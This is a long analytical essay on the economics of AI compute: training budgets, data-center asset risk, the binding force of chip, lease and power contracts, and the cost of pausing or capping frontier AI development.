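Epoch AI had estimated that within two years the largest training run would need the equivalent of 2.5 million H100s. A company that can train a leading model on about 29,000 H100s for 100 days, around 1% of that number, doesn't need a gigawatt site for training, and such a site will be used mostly for other work.

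The figure covers most Claude models, but the forum commenter Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more compute. He guesses that the company's next big pre-training run will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations. On the same assumptions, that means some 430,000 H100s for 100 days, enough to fill a good part of a very large site. However, backslashN notes that the figure already includes post-training.

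Anthropic may not have expected to keep using so little training compute. In early 2025 it told Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but that future models would be much bigger. Mollick added this to an article, and the software developer Willison (2025) quoted it.

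### Where the recent gains came from

Kaplan attributes most of the growth in capabilities over the past few years to algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get more out of the same computing. A Chinese account of his article, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives some of the data. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pretraining losses, but their scores on Anthropic's index of general capability rose from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3.

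Reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards a model for good answers, accounts for much of the difference. It runs on the same kind of chip as pre-training, so these gains are good evidence that the chips don't determine the details of the training approach. They are weaker evidence that progress needs little computing, because reinforcement learning also uses a lot of computing, which pre-training loss doesn't measure.

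IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more algorithmic research, even if training runs grow little. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so its training-compute figures may not apply to them. His claim about efficiency is favorable to Anthropic, but he used the figures to argue for a lower regulatory threshold, which he thinks would affect Anthropic more than most developers.

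An earlier statistical study, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), suggests the opposite. It examined 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and estimated how much each model's score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning depended on its training compute, release date and developer. For the best models, compute explained 80% to 90% of performance.

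The size of the increase in computing explains most of that result. By their estimates, ten times as much computing multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. Training computing for the top models grew roughly 5,000-fold, which multiplies the odds by about 19. Improvements in methods shared across the industry had the same effect as 7.5 times as much computing, which only doubles the odds.

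The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Mertens and colleagues calculated each model's computing from its size and the amount of text it was trained on, a method that largely misses reinforcement learning. Their data also end just as reasoning models were spreading, and the top model in their last period is GPT-4.5, which ranks well below o3 on Anthropic's index. For 2026, Kaplan's figures are the better guide, at least to his own company. But the study is a reason not to assume that better methods could have produced the earlier gains without the chips.

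The study itself found large efficiency gains below the frontier. Among the major developers, the computing needed to reach a modest fixed score fell by a factor of 50. Even within one company, a model near the top of the efficiency range got about 41 times as much out of its computing as one near the bottom. A developer can therefore do much better or worse with the same amount of hardware.

### New methods need computing too

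Kaplan adds that computing is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, for generating artificial training data and for reinforcement learning. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ operations in one training run, even if it put no limit on the speed of its research. It could still use an enormous amount of computing on the work leading up to that run.

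A simple model gives a sense of how much this matters. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which progress in software depends on both research labor and computing for experiments:

progress ∝ labor⁰·⁵⁵ × computing⁰·⁴⁵

If a company halved its computing for experiments and kept the same researchers, progress would slow by about 27%. To make up the loss, the researchers, human or AI, would have to do about 1.8 times as much work. Both figures depend on assumed exponents, but the general point is sound, since researchers have to test their ideas to find out which ones work. Tadepalli applies the same reasoning to an estimate by the evaluation group METR that AI caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Once he allows for the growth in computing that probably accompanied the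 acceleration, AI's share drops below half.

Small experiments can also mislead. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes methods that help little, or even do harm, in small training runs but help more and more as runs get larger. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, appears to be one of them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared it with an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach an easy target for predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. A researcher who tried both designs only at small scale would have seen much less reason to switch.

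Some people who want to restrict data centers for safety reasons conclude that fewer chips would slow every approach to AI, including ones nobody has invented yet. Others worry that restrictions could backfire. They argue that language models absorb so much money and talent that the build-out may be delaying whatever would replace them, and that a developer that could no longer scale might look for the replacement sooner. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. The first argument looks somewhat stronger because most plausible successors would run on GPUs, but it would fail for a method that needed very different hardware.

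The reuse argument is persuasive that developers can change their training approach, and reasonably persuasive that they can change their pace. It doesn't show that they could use much less computing. If anything, owners have more reason to keep their chips running if the chips are useful for everything in AI.

### Assets that could lose their value

The argument that the investment is fragile usually starts with revenue. *When it all comes crashing down*, a December 2025 article by the journalist Jeremy Hsu in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, cites a forecast by the consultancy Bain & Company. Bain calculated that meeting demand for AI computing would take $500 billion of new data centers a year, and that companies would need $2 trillion in annual revenue to pay for them. It expected the companies to fall $800 billion short.

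Hsu thinks the finances are already strained. By June 2025, five of the largest technology companies were putting 60% of their operating cash flow into capital spending and had begun to raise money through complicated debt deals. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies financial manias, told him that nobody fully understands these deals until they fail. Construction that depends on new loans stops when lenders lose confidence, even if the borrowers have already built a lot.

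Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton University, writes that AI chips lose most of their value within a few years, as better ones appear and heavy use wears them out. He doubts that newcomers could challenge the big companies with three-year-old chips bought in a fire sale. Ari Peskoe, an electricity law specialist at Harvard, thinks much of the local power equipment would probably be unnecessary without the data centers, but new power plants could serve other customers where there was demand, and long-distance transmission lines would be useful in many circumstances.

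A technical breakthrough could have a similar effect even if customers kept coming. Friedman argues in *What if We're Building too Much AI Infrastructure?* that companies are building facilities meant to last decades around a combination of transformers and GPUs that may last only a few more years. He estimates that servers last three to five years, cooling and power equipment 15 to 20, and substations and transmission lines 30 or more. Chips that computed with light, or that imitated the brain's sparse signals, might need far less power and cooling. Huge sites would then be the wrong size for the work, and tenants would let their leases expire, leaving sites that Friedman compares to dead shopping malls.

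Later events have weakened parts of this case. Friedman wrote before GPT-5 and thought scaling was already bringing diminishing returns, but scores on Anthropic's capability index have since risen from 127 for GPT-4o to 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2. Hsu described companies spending $72 billion to $125 billion a year each. The four largest hyperscalers each plan to spend more than $125 billion in 2026, so capital has not left yet. However, a year without a crash doesn't prove the assets are safe, and these companies have much less spare cash than they did. Friedman's point about mismatched lifetimes also holds whether or not his forecast for transformers was right.

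### The more reusable the assets, the less they can be stranded

The argument that developers can switch easily because their chips are reusable is hard to combine with the argument that switching will ruin them. The $40 billion site earns $5 billion a year after avoidable costs. If a new training method made its present work obsolete but the site could earn $4 billion a year doing something else, the owner would lose $1 billion a year. If it could earn only $500 million, the owner would lose $4.5 billion a year. The same loss that strands the asset also makes the owner reluctant to change.

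A reader of Friedman's article made a similar objection. One of Chicago's largest data centers began around 1920 as a printing plant for catalogs and phone books. It had strong floors for the presses, plenty of power and a site beside a railway, along which companies later laid fiber-optic cable. The reader concluded that somebody will always want space, power and cooling. The example suggests that buildings can be reused, but it doesn't show the same for chips, which account for most of the investment.

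Much of the disagreement comes from treating different events and different assets as one:

| What changes | AI chips | Buildings and power supply |
|---|---|---|
| A new training method that runs well on GPUs | Keep most of their value | Keep most of their value |
| A method that needs much less computing for each task | Lose value unless people use AI much more | Lose some value unless people use AI much more |
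| A much better kind of chip | Lose most of their value | Remain useful if the new chips have similar needs |
| Customers who will pay much less for AI | Lose most of their value | Depend on demand from other industries |

AI chips can handle many kinds of AI work but have almost no use outside it. A developer can therefore change its training method and keep using the chips it has, but a general collapse in AI revenue would leave them without a profitable use.

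Fragility also frees developers only in certain circumstances. An owner who stands to lose $4.5 billion a year has a strong reason to resist the new method, and a company that controlled the whole market might succeed. In a competitive market, a rival with fewer old assets can adopt the method anyway, and lenders can refuse to finance another site. The owner then has to change course or go out of business. Changing under that pressure leaves a developer with less choice than being able to reassign chips at will, and it does little to help a company that wants to slow down before a crisis.

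### Expected profit and competition

A simpler explanation for the continued spending is that companies expect the next data center to make a profit, or fear losing customers to competitors that build more. Neither reason depends on the money already spent. Mertens and colleagues suggest that the link between computing and leading performance helps explain the race to invest. If a company can't stay at the frontier without more computing, it has a reason to buy more, even if it owns none today.

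The growth of the newer developers supports this explanation. Epoch AI attributes the fast growth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing to rising revenue and funding. Neither company began with a large stock of old data centers to protect, so past spending can hardly have started their expansion. It could still influence them now that they have large obligations, as well as the hyperscalers that supply them.

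While expected revenue is rising, all the explanations predict more construction. Telling them apart requires seeing what companies order after the outlook gets worse. Imagine two companies that each expect a new $40 billion site to bring in $10 billion a year, well below the $13.6 billion it needs. One has already spent $200 billion on data centers and the other $10 billion. If expected profit governs their decisions, neither will order the site, but if past spending does, the first company will be more likely to go ahead.

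Competition complicates the comparison, because a company might accept a loss on the site to avoid a bigger loss of customers. The most informative test would therefore come after rivals had also credibly stopped building. If a company kept placing orders then without expecting a profit, that would be strong evidence that past investment was driving it to continue. If orders stopped across the industry, even at the companies with the most to write off, expected profit and competition would better explain the earlier building.

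New orders are a better sign than total capital spending of whether developers can change course, because spending would stay high for a year or two in either case as suppliers delivered equipment ordered earlier. Any judgment of whether a new order made sense would have to allow for real savings from past investment, such as spare grid capacity. Independent forecasts of demand would be a better basis for that judgment than the companies' own, since executives who want to justify earlier spending may persuade themselves that demand will recover.

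OpenAI's withdrawal from the Abilene expansion shows that a developer can abandon a project after work has begun. But OpenAI withdrew during a boom, when it had other sites to choose from. The decisive comparison would be with how developers act during a long fall in expected revenue, which the industry has not yet gone through.

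## How binding the contracts are, and on whom

If expected revenue fell for a long time, a company could immediately stop placing new orders, but it would still owe money on existing ones. How much it would have to pay depends on its contracts. Some require full payment whatever happens, some let the buyer cancel for a fee, and a few let either side end the agreement within months.

### More than $3 trillion in commitments

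In August 2026 the Wall Street Journal added up the commitments that nine companies had disclosed in the footnotes of their filings. 凤凰网's *AI军备竞赛成本被低估* (2026), a Chinese account of the analysis, gives the total as about $3 trillion, mostly for AI. Leases that had not yet begun made up $1.2 trillion, about four times as much as a year earlier. Purchase commitments made up another $1.9 trillion. The companies cannot cancel most of these contracts, even if the revenue they expect does not arrive.

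The nine companies were Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, SpaceX and the chip companies Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD. Counting buyers and sellers together inflates the total somewhat. If Microsoft commits to buying Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia commits to buying the memory that goes into them, some of the money is counted twice.

Bloomberg's October count mostly avoids this problem because it covers only five companies that buy data-center equipment. Stanciuc (2026), in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*, reports that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed $1.3 trillion to future leases and $1.9 trillion to other orders. Some of these commitments are not for AI, such as Meta's for headset parts and Alphabet's and Amazon's for licences for films and other content. Microsoft's purchase figure dates from June (金融界, *美股科技巨头加码“烧钱”！AI支出承诺超3万亿美元*, 2026), and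 the count excludes existing debt and leases already under way.

The companies also measure their commitments differently. Sean (2026), in *Purchase Commitments, Explained*, compares three of their filings for the end of September:

| Company | Purchases | Leases not yet begun | What the purchase figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $924 billion | $131 billion | Includes open orders; uses the contractual maximum in long-term deals where price or volume can vary |
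| Meta | $455 billion | $356 billion | Only contracts it cannot cancel; uses the minimum where amounts can vary |
| Amazon | $254 billion | $165 billion | Leaves out routine orders it can generally cancel; uses the minimum where amounts can vary |

Alphabet's figure is therefore closer to the most it might have to pay, while the other two are closer to the least. Some of the gap between Alphabet and Amazon comes from this difference in method, but the filings don't show how much.

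Most of these obligations are very recent. According to Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think*, Alphabet's long-term commitments rose from $72.5 billion in 2025 to $707 billion in mid-2026, so it took on about 90% of the later total in half a year. Meta's grew more slowly. In March 2026, its *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026) listed $238 billion of contracts it could not cancel and $183 billion of leases not yet begun. By September, the two together had almost doubled to $810 billion. Contracts this new can hardly explain why the companies began building so fast, though they may explain why the companies find it hard to stop.

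### Why the commitments stay off the balance sheet

A balance sheet lists what a company owns and owes on a particular day. Under American accounting rules, a contract to buy servers next year usually doesn't appear on today's balance sheet, because the supplier hasn't delivered anything and the buyer doesn't yet have to pay. When the servers arrive, the buyer records both the equipment and the bill. Similarly, a tenant records a lease when the landlord makes the building available.

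Leung (2026), in *No, Big Tech Isn’t Hiding $1.65 Trillion of Debt*, objects to calling the commitments hidden debt. He found that the five companies in Bloomberg's count had about $430 billion of actual debt, and that the viral figure of $1.65 trillion consisted of leases not yet begun and purchase commitments. All of it was in public filings. But he also stresses that these are contracts, not spending plans that a company can drop when it likes. He is right on both points, and the second matters more for lock-in.

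The totals also add up payments many years apart as if they all fell due today. Suppose a company signs a lease at $1 billion a year for 15 years. The payments add up to $15 billion, but when the lease begins, at an interest rate of 6%, the company records a debt of:

$1 billion × (1 − 1.06⁻¹⁵) ÷ 0.06 ≈ $9.7 billion

That is 35% less than the headline figure. *Big Tech Off-Balance Sheet Concerns*, from MBI Deep Dives, an investor's newsletter, cites an estimate by the accounting analyst Olga Usvyatsky that the gap is about 20% for leases already under way. According to the newsletter, the gap is likely to be larger for the new data center leases because they start later and last longer.

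### Chips and memory

Equipment purchases are the largest category and the most important for scaling, since they determine how much new computing power arrives. Alphabet has the largest commitments of this kind. In its filing for June 2026, Alphabet (2026) describes them mainly as long-term supply agreements that secure factories' future production for its technical infrastructure and inventory. It expected them to generally run through 2030. Sean reports that, three months later, Alphabet had agreements running through 2032 and expected to make most of the payments by the end of 2031.

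Companies rarely publish the terms on which they could get out of such agreements. Where a contract sets no special penalty, American commercial law provides a default. A supplier whose customer refuses the goods can sell them to someone else and claim the difference:

amount owed = contract price − resale price + costs of the resale − expenses saved

Suppose a buyer agrees to pay $10 billion for memory chips and then refuses them. If the supplier can resell them for $9.5 billion at a cost of $100 million, the buyer owes $600 million. If the market collapses and they sell for only $3 billion, the buyer owes $7.1 billion. A buyer that accepted the chips and sold them itself would lose a similar amount.

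The cost of leaving a contract depends on what other buyers are doing. While memory is in short supply, a single company that changed its mind could probably pass its order to a competitor at a small loss. If the whole industry stopped buying at once, each company would owe nearly the full price. Contracts for future factory capacity may be stricter, because the supplier may have built a production line for one customer and will want that customer to pay for it.

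Some suppliers have also asked for security in advance. Meta reported in March that it had set aside $5 billion in money market funds under one multi-year purchase agreement and could not use the money elsewhere until it met its obligations. Other contracts are looser. Meta may have to buy up to $14.7 billion of cloud computing over five years, but that amount falls if the provider finds other customers for the capacity.

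### Leases and the Hyperion guarantee

A tenant that leaves a data center early normally owes the rest of the rent, less whatever the landlord can get from a new tenant. Some of Meta's leases last 30 years. To avoid signing for that long, companies have begun to combine short leases with guarantees. The best-known example is Hyperion, the data center Meta is building in Louisiana.

Meta is managing construction and will use the site but owns only a minority of it. 金融界's *9家科技巨头背后还有3万亿美元“隐藏账单* (2026) reports that funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own most of the joint venture, which raised about $27 billion by selling bonds. Meta's rent will pay the bondholders. Its first lease runs for only four years from 2029, for a total of about $12.3 billion, and Meta can extend the arrangement to as long as 20 years.

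Bondholders would not normally lend $27 billion against $12.3 billion in rent, so Meta has promised to make up their losses if it leaves before the 20 years are over and the site has lost too much value. When Meta announced the venture in October 2025, it said that the payment was capped and that the guarantee covered the first 16 years of operation. Meta has not recorded the guarantee as a debt because it thinks it is unlikely to have to pay.

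A simplified example shows who would lose if Meta left in 2033, after the first lease. Suppose the venture still owed its bondholders $25 billion and the cap on Meta's payment was $18 billion. (Both numbers are invented for the example.)

| Value of the site in 2033 | Left for the venture's owners | Paid by Meta under the guarantee | Lost by bondholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | $5 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
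| $15 billion | Nothing | $10 billion | Nothing |
| $5 billion | Nothing | $18 billion | $2 billion |

The owners lose money first. They are mainly the investors in Blue Owl's funds, though Meta also has a smaller stake. Meta pays next, and the bondholders lose money only if the site is nearly worthless. But a mostly empty data center in rural Louisiana might be worth very little if demand for AI had collapsed.

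Meta could still gain by leaving. If the rent stayed at about $3.1 billion a year, another 16 years would cost it $49 billion, or about $31 billion in 2033 money at 6% interest. In the middle row of the table, Meta could avoid that rent by paying $10 billion, so leaving would be the better choice if using the site for those 16 years were worth less than about $21 billion to it. But the guarantee makes leaving much more expensive than it would be under the four-year lease alone. Meta's reported commitments include only the first four years, so they probably understate how far the company is bound at Hyperion.

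These arrangements also spread risk to people who have never dealt with Meta. Axios cites Morgan Stanley researchers who found that suppliers borrow against purchase commitments, much as property developers borrow against leases. Suppliers and developers can then build before the technology company has paid anything or recorded a debt. If the company later asked for easier terms, it would be negotiating with lenders as well as the supplier.

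### Electricity

Power contracts can last almost as long as the longest leases. Alphabet's energy agreements have terms of up to 26 years, and some of its obligations continue until 2054. The agreements generally include take-or-pay provisions, which require Alphabet to pay for a minimum quantity even if it uses less, and what Alphabet calls "substantive termination fees". As of June, Alphabet had also guaranteed up to $7.6 billion of orders its power suppliers had placed for equipment with long waiting times. If it has to pay, it may receive some of the equipment, which it could probably sell while turbines and transformers remain scarce.

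Some energy contracts have no minimum. Meta has clean energy agreements of up to 25 years that set no fixed volume, so it does not include them in its total. It may still have to buy the power, because contracts with wind and solar farms often oblige the customer to buy whatever the farm produces, and nobody knows that amount in advance.

Data centers that take electricity from the public grid usually buy it under a tariff, a set of prices and conditions that a state regulator approves. Ordinary tariffs charge mostly for what a customer uses, so if a utility builds expensive lines and substations for a data center that then uses half the expected power, other customers have to cover the difference.

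In July 2025, Ohio's regulator approved a special tariff for AEP Ohio, the utility that serves the Columbus area. New data centers above 25 megawatts must pay for at least 85% of the capacity they have reserved, for up to 12 years, including four years to build up to full use. A data center that reserved 100 megawatts and used only 40 would still pay for 85. Data centers must also show that they can afford to pay, and they owe an exit fee if they cancel. The payments cover the grid, and large customers in Ohio buy their electricity separately.

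When the tariff took effect, requests to AEP Ohio from proposed data centers fell from about 30,000 megawatts to about 13,000. Some developers probably went to other states, but many of the requests seem to have been speculative. Plans that cost nothing to announce are therefore a poor measure of how much capacity companies feel bound to build.

Even strict tariffs commit customers for less time than the equipment lasts. If a utility recovers the cost of a transmission line in equal parts over 40 years, and its customer leaves after 12, 70% of the cost is still unrecovered. A new customer may take over the line, but if none does, the utility's other customers will probably pay.

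Hyperion has the same problem on a larger scale. In August 2025 Louisiana's regulator allowed the utility Entergy to build three gas power plants, totaling about 2,260 megawatts, mainly to serve the site. Meta agreed to a 15-year electricity contract, but gas plants usually run for 30 years or more. If Meta left when the contract ended, Entergy would have to find new demand for the plants or recover the remaining cost from households and businesses. Meta's guarantee to the bondholders who financed the data center would not protect these customers.

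Long-term purchases of nuclear power leave the buyer less exposed. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy electricity for 20 years from a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which its owner, Constellation, is restarting for the purpose. In 2025 Meta signed a 20-year agreement for the output of a Constellation plant in Illinois. These reactors supply the grid, so other customers could use the electricity if Microsoft or Meta no longer needed it.

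The buyer would then lose only the difference between its contract price and the market price. The Pennsylvania reactor has a capacity of 835 megawatts. If it ran 90% of the time and the market price was $20 per megawatt-hour below Microsoft's, the loss would be:

835 × 8,760 × 0.9 × $20 ≈ $132 million a year

That is less than a thousandth of the $170 billion Microsoft plans to invest in 2026, so a 20-year power contract by itself would hardly discourage a company of this size from changing course.

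### Contracts between developers and clouds

AI developers mostly rent their computing, and for them the obligations are far larger relative to income. Anthropic disclosed its commitments when it prepared to sell shares to the public. Fortune reported a total of about $895 billion in November 2026, and an amendment to the filing soon raised it slightly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the dates, from which the yearly averages follow:

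| Period | Total due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $68 billion a year. If revenue stopped growing, the commitments for the next twelve months would use all of it, before salaries or any other cost. By 2028 the company would need substantially more revenue than it has now just to pay for computing. Amodei said in December 2025 that the company plans for growth near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, a level it expects to exceed nine times out of ten. Even this cautious plan seems to require a lot of growth.

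Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion and Amazon $110 billion regardless of how much computing it uses, with some exceptions. About 24% of the original $895.4 billion total, or $213.8 billion, came from agreements that a party can terminate or that depend on conditions not yet met.

That 24% probably overstates Anthropic's own freedom to end its contracts. Many of the conditions concern the supplier, which may still have to find financing, a site or official permits. If the supplier fails to get them, the contract may end, but Anthropic cannot end it merely because it wants less computing. The flexible agreements account for only $4.3 billion of the $69.8 billion that the earlier filing listed for the next twelve months. The total also leaves out an estimated $150–175 billion of further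 payments under agreements with no fixed value.

Anthropic's contract with SpaceX is much less binding. According to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month to use SpaceX's Colossus data centers until May 2029, which could add up to $45 billion. But either side can leave with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic could get out by paying about $3.75 billion, a twelfth of that total. SpaceX can also take the computing back on the same notice, so Anthropic isn't assured of capacity for more than 90 days.

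Other parties sometimes bear part of the developer's risk. In mid-2026 investment firms were arranging about $36 billion of debt to buy Google-designed chips and lease them to Anthropic. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that Broadcom, which helps make the chips, was to support their resale value for the most senior lenders. If the deal closed on those terms, a fall in the price of used chips would hurt Broadcom and the junior lenders as well as Anthropic.

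A developer's obligations are also only as firm as its ability to pay. Alphabet and Microsoft have large, profitable businesses that a supplier could pursue in court, while Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. If Anthropic couldn't pay, Google and Amazon would have to accept less money or take back the computing capacity, and they would still owe their own suppliers for the chips, so the risk returns to the hyperscalers. Adding Anthropic's $900 billion to the $3 trillion would count some of the same data centers and chips twice.

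An announced plan can differ greatly from a contract, as OpenAI's case shows. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. By February 2026, CNBC reported, OpenAI was telling investors that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. The $800 billion difference is not simply a cut, because the two figures cover different periods and spending would have risen over time under either plan. But the yearly average fell from about $175 billion to roughly $120 billion, and the new figure was tied more closely to expected revenue.

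Some of the earlier plans were never binding. In September 2025 Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems. Nvidia warned its shareholders that the companies might never reach a final agreement, and in February it invested $30 billion instead. OpenAI's contracts with cloud providers are firmer, including one with Oracle for about $300 billion and one with Microsoft for $250 billion. OpenAI has not published a schedule like Anthropic's, so it is hard to judge how much of its $600 billion it could still avoid spending.

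### Cancelled, delayed and resold capacity

Companies have already backed out of a good deal of capacity. In February 2025 the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft, citing delays in buildings and power supply, had cancelled leases for a couple of hundred megawatts with at least two landlords. Microsoft also let preliminary agreements for larger sites lapse. A month later the bank estimated that Microsoft had abandoned projects totalling about two gigawatts in the United States and Europe. Google and Meta took over some of that capacity.

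That episode shows two common ways out of a commitment. A landlord's delay can release the tenant from an otherwise binding contract, and delays are frequent because of long waits for grid connections and turbines. A company can also give up a reservation before it becomes a lease, as OpenAI seems to have done with the expansion at Abilene.

The third way out is to resell the capacity, as SpaceX does by renting Colossus to Anthropic. Under Meta's agreement, it buys less cloud computing if the provider finds other customers, which has the same effect without Meta having to find them itself.

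All of these exits depended on someone else wanting the capacity or on a supplier being late. In a general downturn, Google and Meta might also be trying to leave their leases, and suppliers would have a strong incentive to deliver on time.

### How much is fixed, and for how long

A large majority of the $3 trillion is probably legally binding. Meta counts only contracts it cannot cancel, and Amazon leaves out routine orders that it can generally cancel. Anthropic has more conditional agreements, but even there about three-quarters of the total has no termination rights or unmet conditions. The main uncertainty is Alphabet, which uses contractual maximums, so its total could be considerably higher than what it will have to pay. Axios notes that companies could also renegotiate, and suppliers might prefer a smaller or later payment to a long dispute with their biggest customer.

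The obligations are heaviest in the next few years. Alphabet owes $213 billion within twelve months, and Meta owes $167 billion by the end of 2027. Amazon has committed $160 billion to property and equipment, with about half due by the end of 2027 and nearly all by the end of 2030. Alphabet expects to make most of its supply payments by the end of 2031.

After that, the companies will mainly owe rent and electricity. MBI Deep Dives uses a broader count, which puts Amazon's obligations at $650 billion, and calculates that almost 60% of that falls after 2030. The newsletter presents this as reassuring because it makes the yearly burden manageable. But the longest commitments are for buildings and power, which have more uses outside AI than chips do. A company could still be paying for a data center in 2045, long after it stopped training models there.

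The contracts commit the companies to adding computing power for roughly five years. Alphabet's purchase commitments are more than four times its planned capital spending for 2026, although some are for content, energy and components it may sell to others. Even if it placed no new orders, chips and other equipment would keep arriving until about 2031. The contracts fix payment and delivery, but Alphabet would owe its suppliers the same amount whether it used the new chips to train larger models, serve more customers or run computing for other companies.

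## What a pause or a slowdown would cost

A developer that slows its research keeps its chips and still has to pay for the ones it has ordered. The cost of slowing down therefore depends mainly on how much the developer can earn by using the chips for other work, and on how long the slowdown lasts.

The cost also depends on the kind of slowdown. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, distinguishes a pause, which stops progress and restarts it later, from pacing, which means choosing the speed of progress. He complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice, so its opponents attack plans that its supporters don't have. The proposals range from starting one training run a few weeks late to building no more data centers.

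### Four measures and the assets they affect

| Measure | Chips already running | Chips and buildings on order | Who is most exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay one training run | Do other work for a few weeks | Unaffected | The developer, if rivals overtake it |
| Cap the share of computing used for capabilities research | Move to customers and safety work | Still useful if customers want the capacity | Developers, if prices fall sharply |
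| Halt all development of stronger models | Run existing models | Add capacity that is mainly useful for existing models | Developers and cloud companies, more so each year |
| Halt data-center construction | Gain value as supply stops growing | Lose much of their value | Chipmakers, builders and owners of unfinished sites |

Delaying one run is cheap even on pessimistic assumptions. Epoch AI's typical one-gigawatt data center costs about $8.5 billion a year. If a developer reserved the whole site for a training run and left it dark for six weeks, it would waste:

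$8.5 billion × 42 ÷ 365 ≈ $0.98 billion

It would save about $70 million of that in electricity. For comparison, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion. In practice, a developer would use the chips for other work, so the loss would be much smaller.

A halt to all development of stronger models is also simple to arrange. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest requiring companies to spend all their computing on inference for customers, as a stopgap until the government can supervise slower training. They think the government could impose such rules with almost no preparation. A full halt might cost the owners of the chips little at first, but it would become more expensive the longer it lasted, because new chips would keep arriving under contracts that run until about 2031. If total capacity kept growing 2.5-fold a year, companies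 would have about six times as much after two years, with the same models to sell on it. Businesses would probably keep finding new uses for those models, but demand would have to grow as fast as capacity to keep prices steady.

Halting construction has nearly the opposite effect. For example, the $40 billion site needs $13.6 billion in annual revenue to be worth building. If a ban stopped work halfway, the owner would have spent $20 billion and could recover only what it got for the land, the power connection and the parts. Without the ban, spending the other $20 billion would have been worthwhile for any revenue above about $8.3 billion a year. Owners of finished data centers would gain, because customers would compete for a fixed supply. Capabilities research could also continue on the existing chips, so a construction ban could cost the industry a great deal without stopping development.

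### Moving computing from research to customers

The most detailed plan for a cap comes from Larsen and Dean, who published it in November 2026 for the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group. A developer would first log every job on its chips, including the type of work, the user and the GPU-hours, and convert usage on different chips into a common unit. It would then classify the jobs, using both AI and people. Anything that makes models more capable would count as capabilities research, even if it also made them safer. That includes experiments, training runs, preparing training data and the company's own use of AI for any of these. The developer would publish each category's share of compute, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check the figures.

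The second part is to reduce the share that goes to capabilities research. Larsen and Dean illustrate it with this example:

| Use of computing | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers, which check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The columns fall slightly short of 100%. The remainder appears to be customer use that the developer also trains on, which counts toward capabilities.

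Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an *intelligence explosion* by about a year. In an intelligence explosion, AI progress accelerates rapidly because AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the research even faster. They assume that developers respect the cap, which is somewhat stricter than the split in the example. They call the estimate rough, say they are not very confident in any detail of the plan, and doubt that a year would be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable.

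The equation that Tadepalli used for research progress gives a rough check. Cutting the computing for experiments from 64% to 15% of the total, with the same research labor, would reduce the speed of progress to:

(15 ÷ 64)^0.45 ≈ 0.52

At about half speed, a year's research takes nearly two years, so the cap could plausibly delay an intelligence explosion by a year if developers were about a year of full-speed research away from one when the cap began. However, AI now does much of the research labor, and it runs on the same chips as the experiments. If AI did all of the labor, the cap would reduce labor along with experiments, and progress would fall to 23% of full speed. The cap would then cause a one-year delay even if developers were only about four months of full-speed research away.

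The faster companies build data centers, the less a fixed percentage cap on computing for capabilities research would delay AI development. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that needs 18 months at full speed to go from automating programming to building AI that outperforms top experts. Halving the share of computing used for capabilities research, from 50% to 25%, delays the finish by 4.1 months. The developer's total computing doubles every six months in this scenario, so after six months 25% amounts to as much computing as 50% did at the start. Without that growth, the delay would be 7.5 months.

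Developers could also cheat by doing research on undeclared computing or labeling research as something else. Larsen and Dean think the basic audit would not withstand much cheating, but that stronger checks could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the developer's computing, a developer that reported using 15% for research could really be using 21%. That would weaken the cap, but the share would still be far below 64%.

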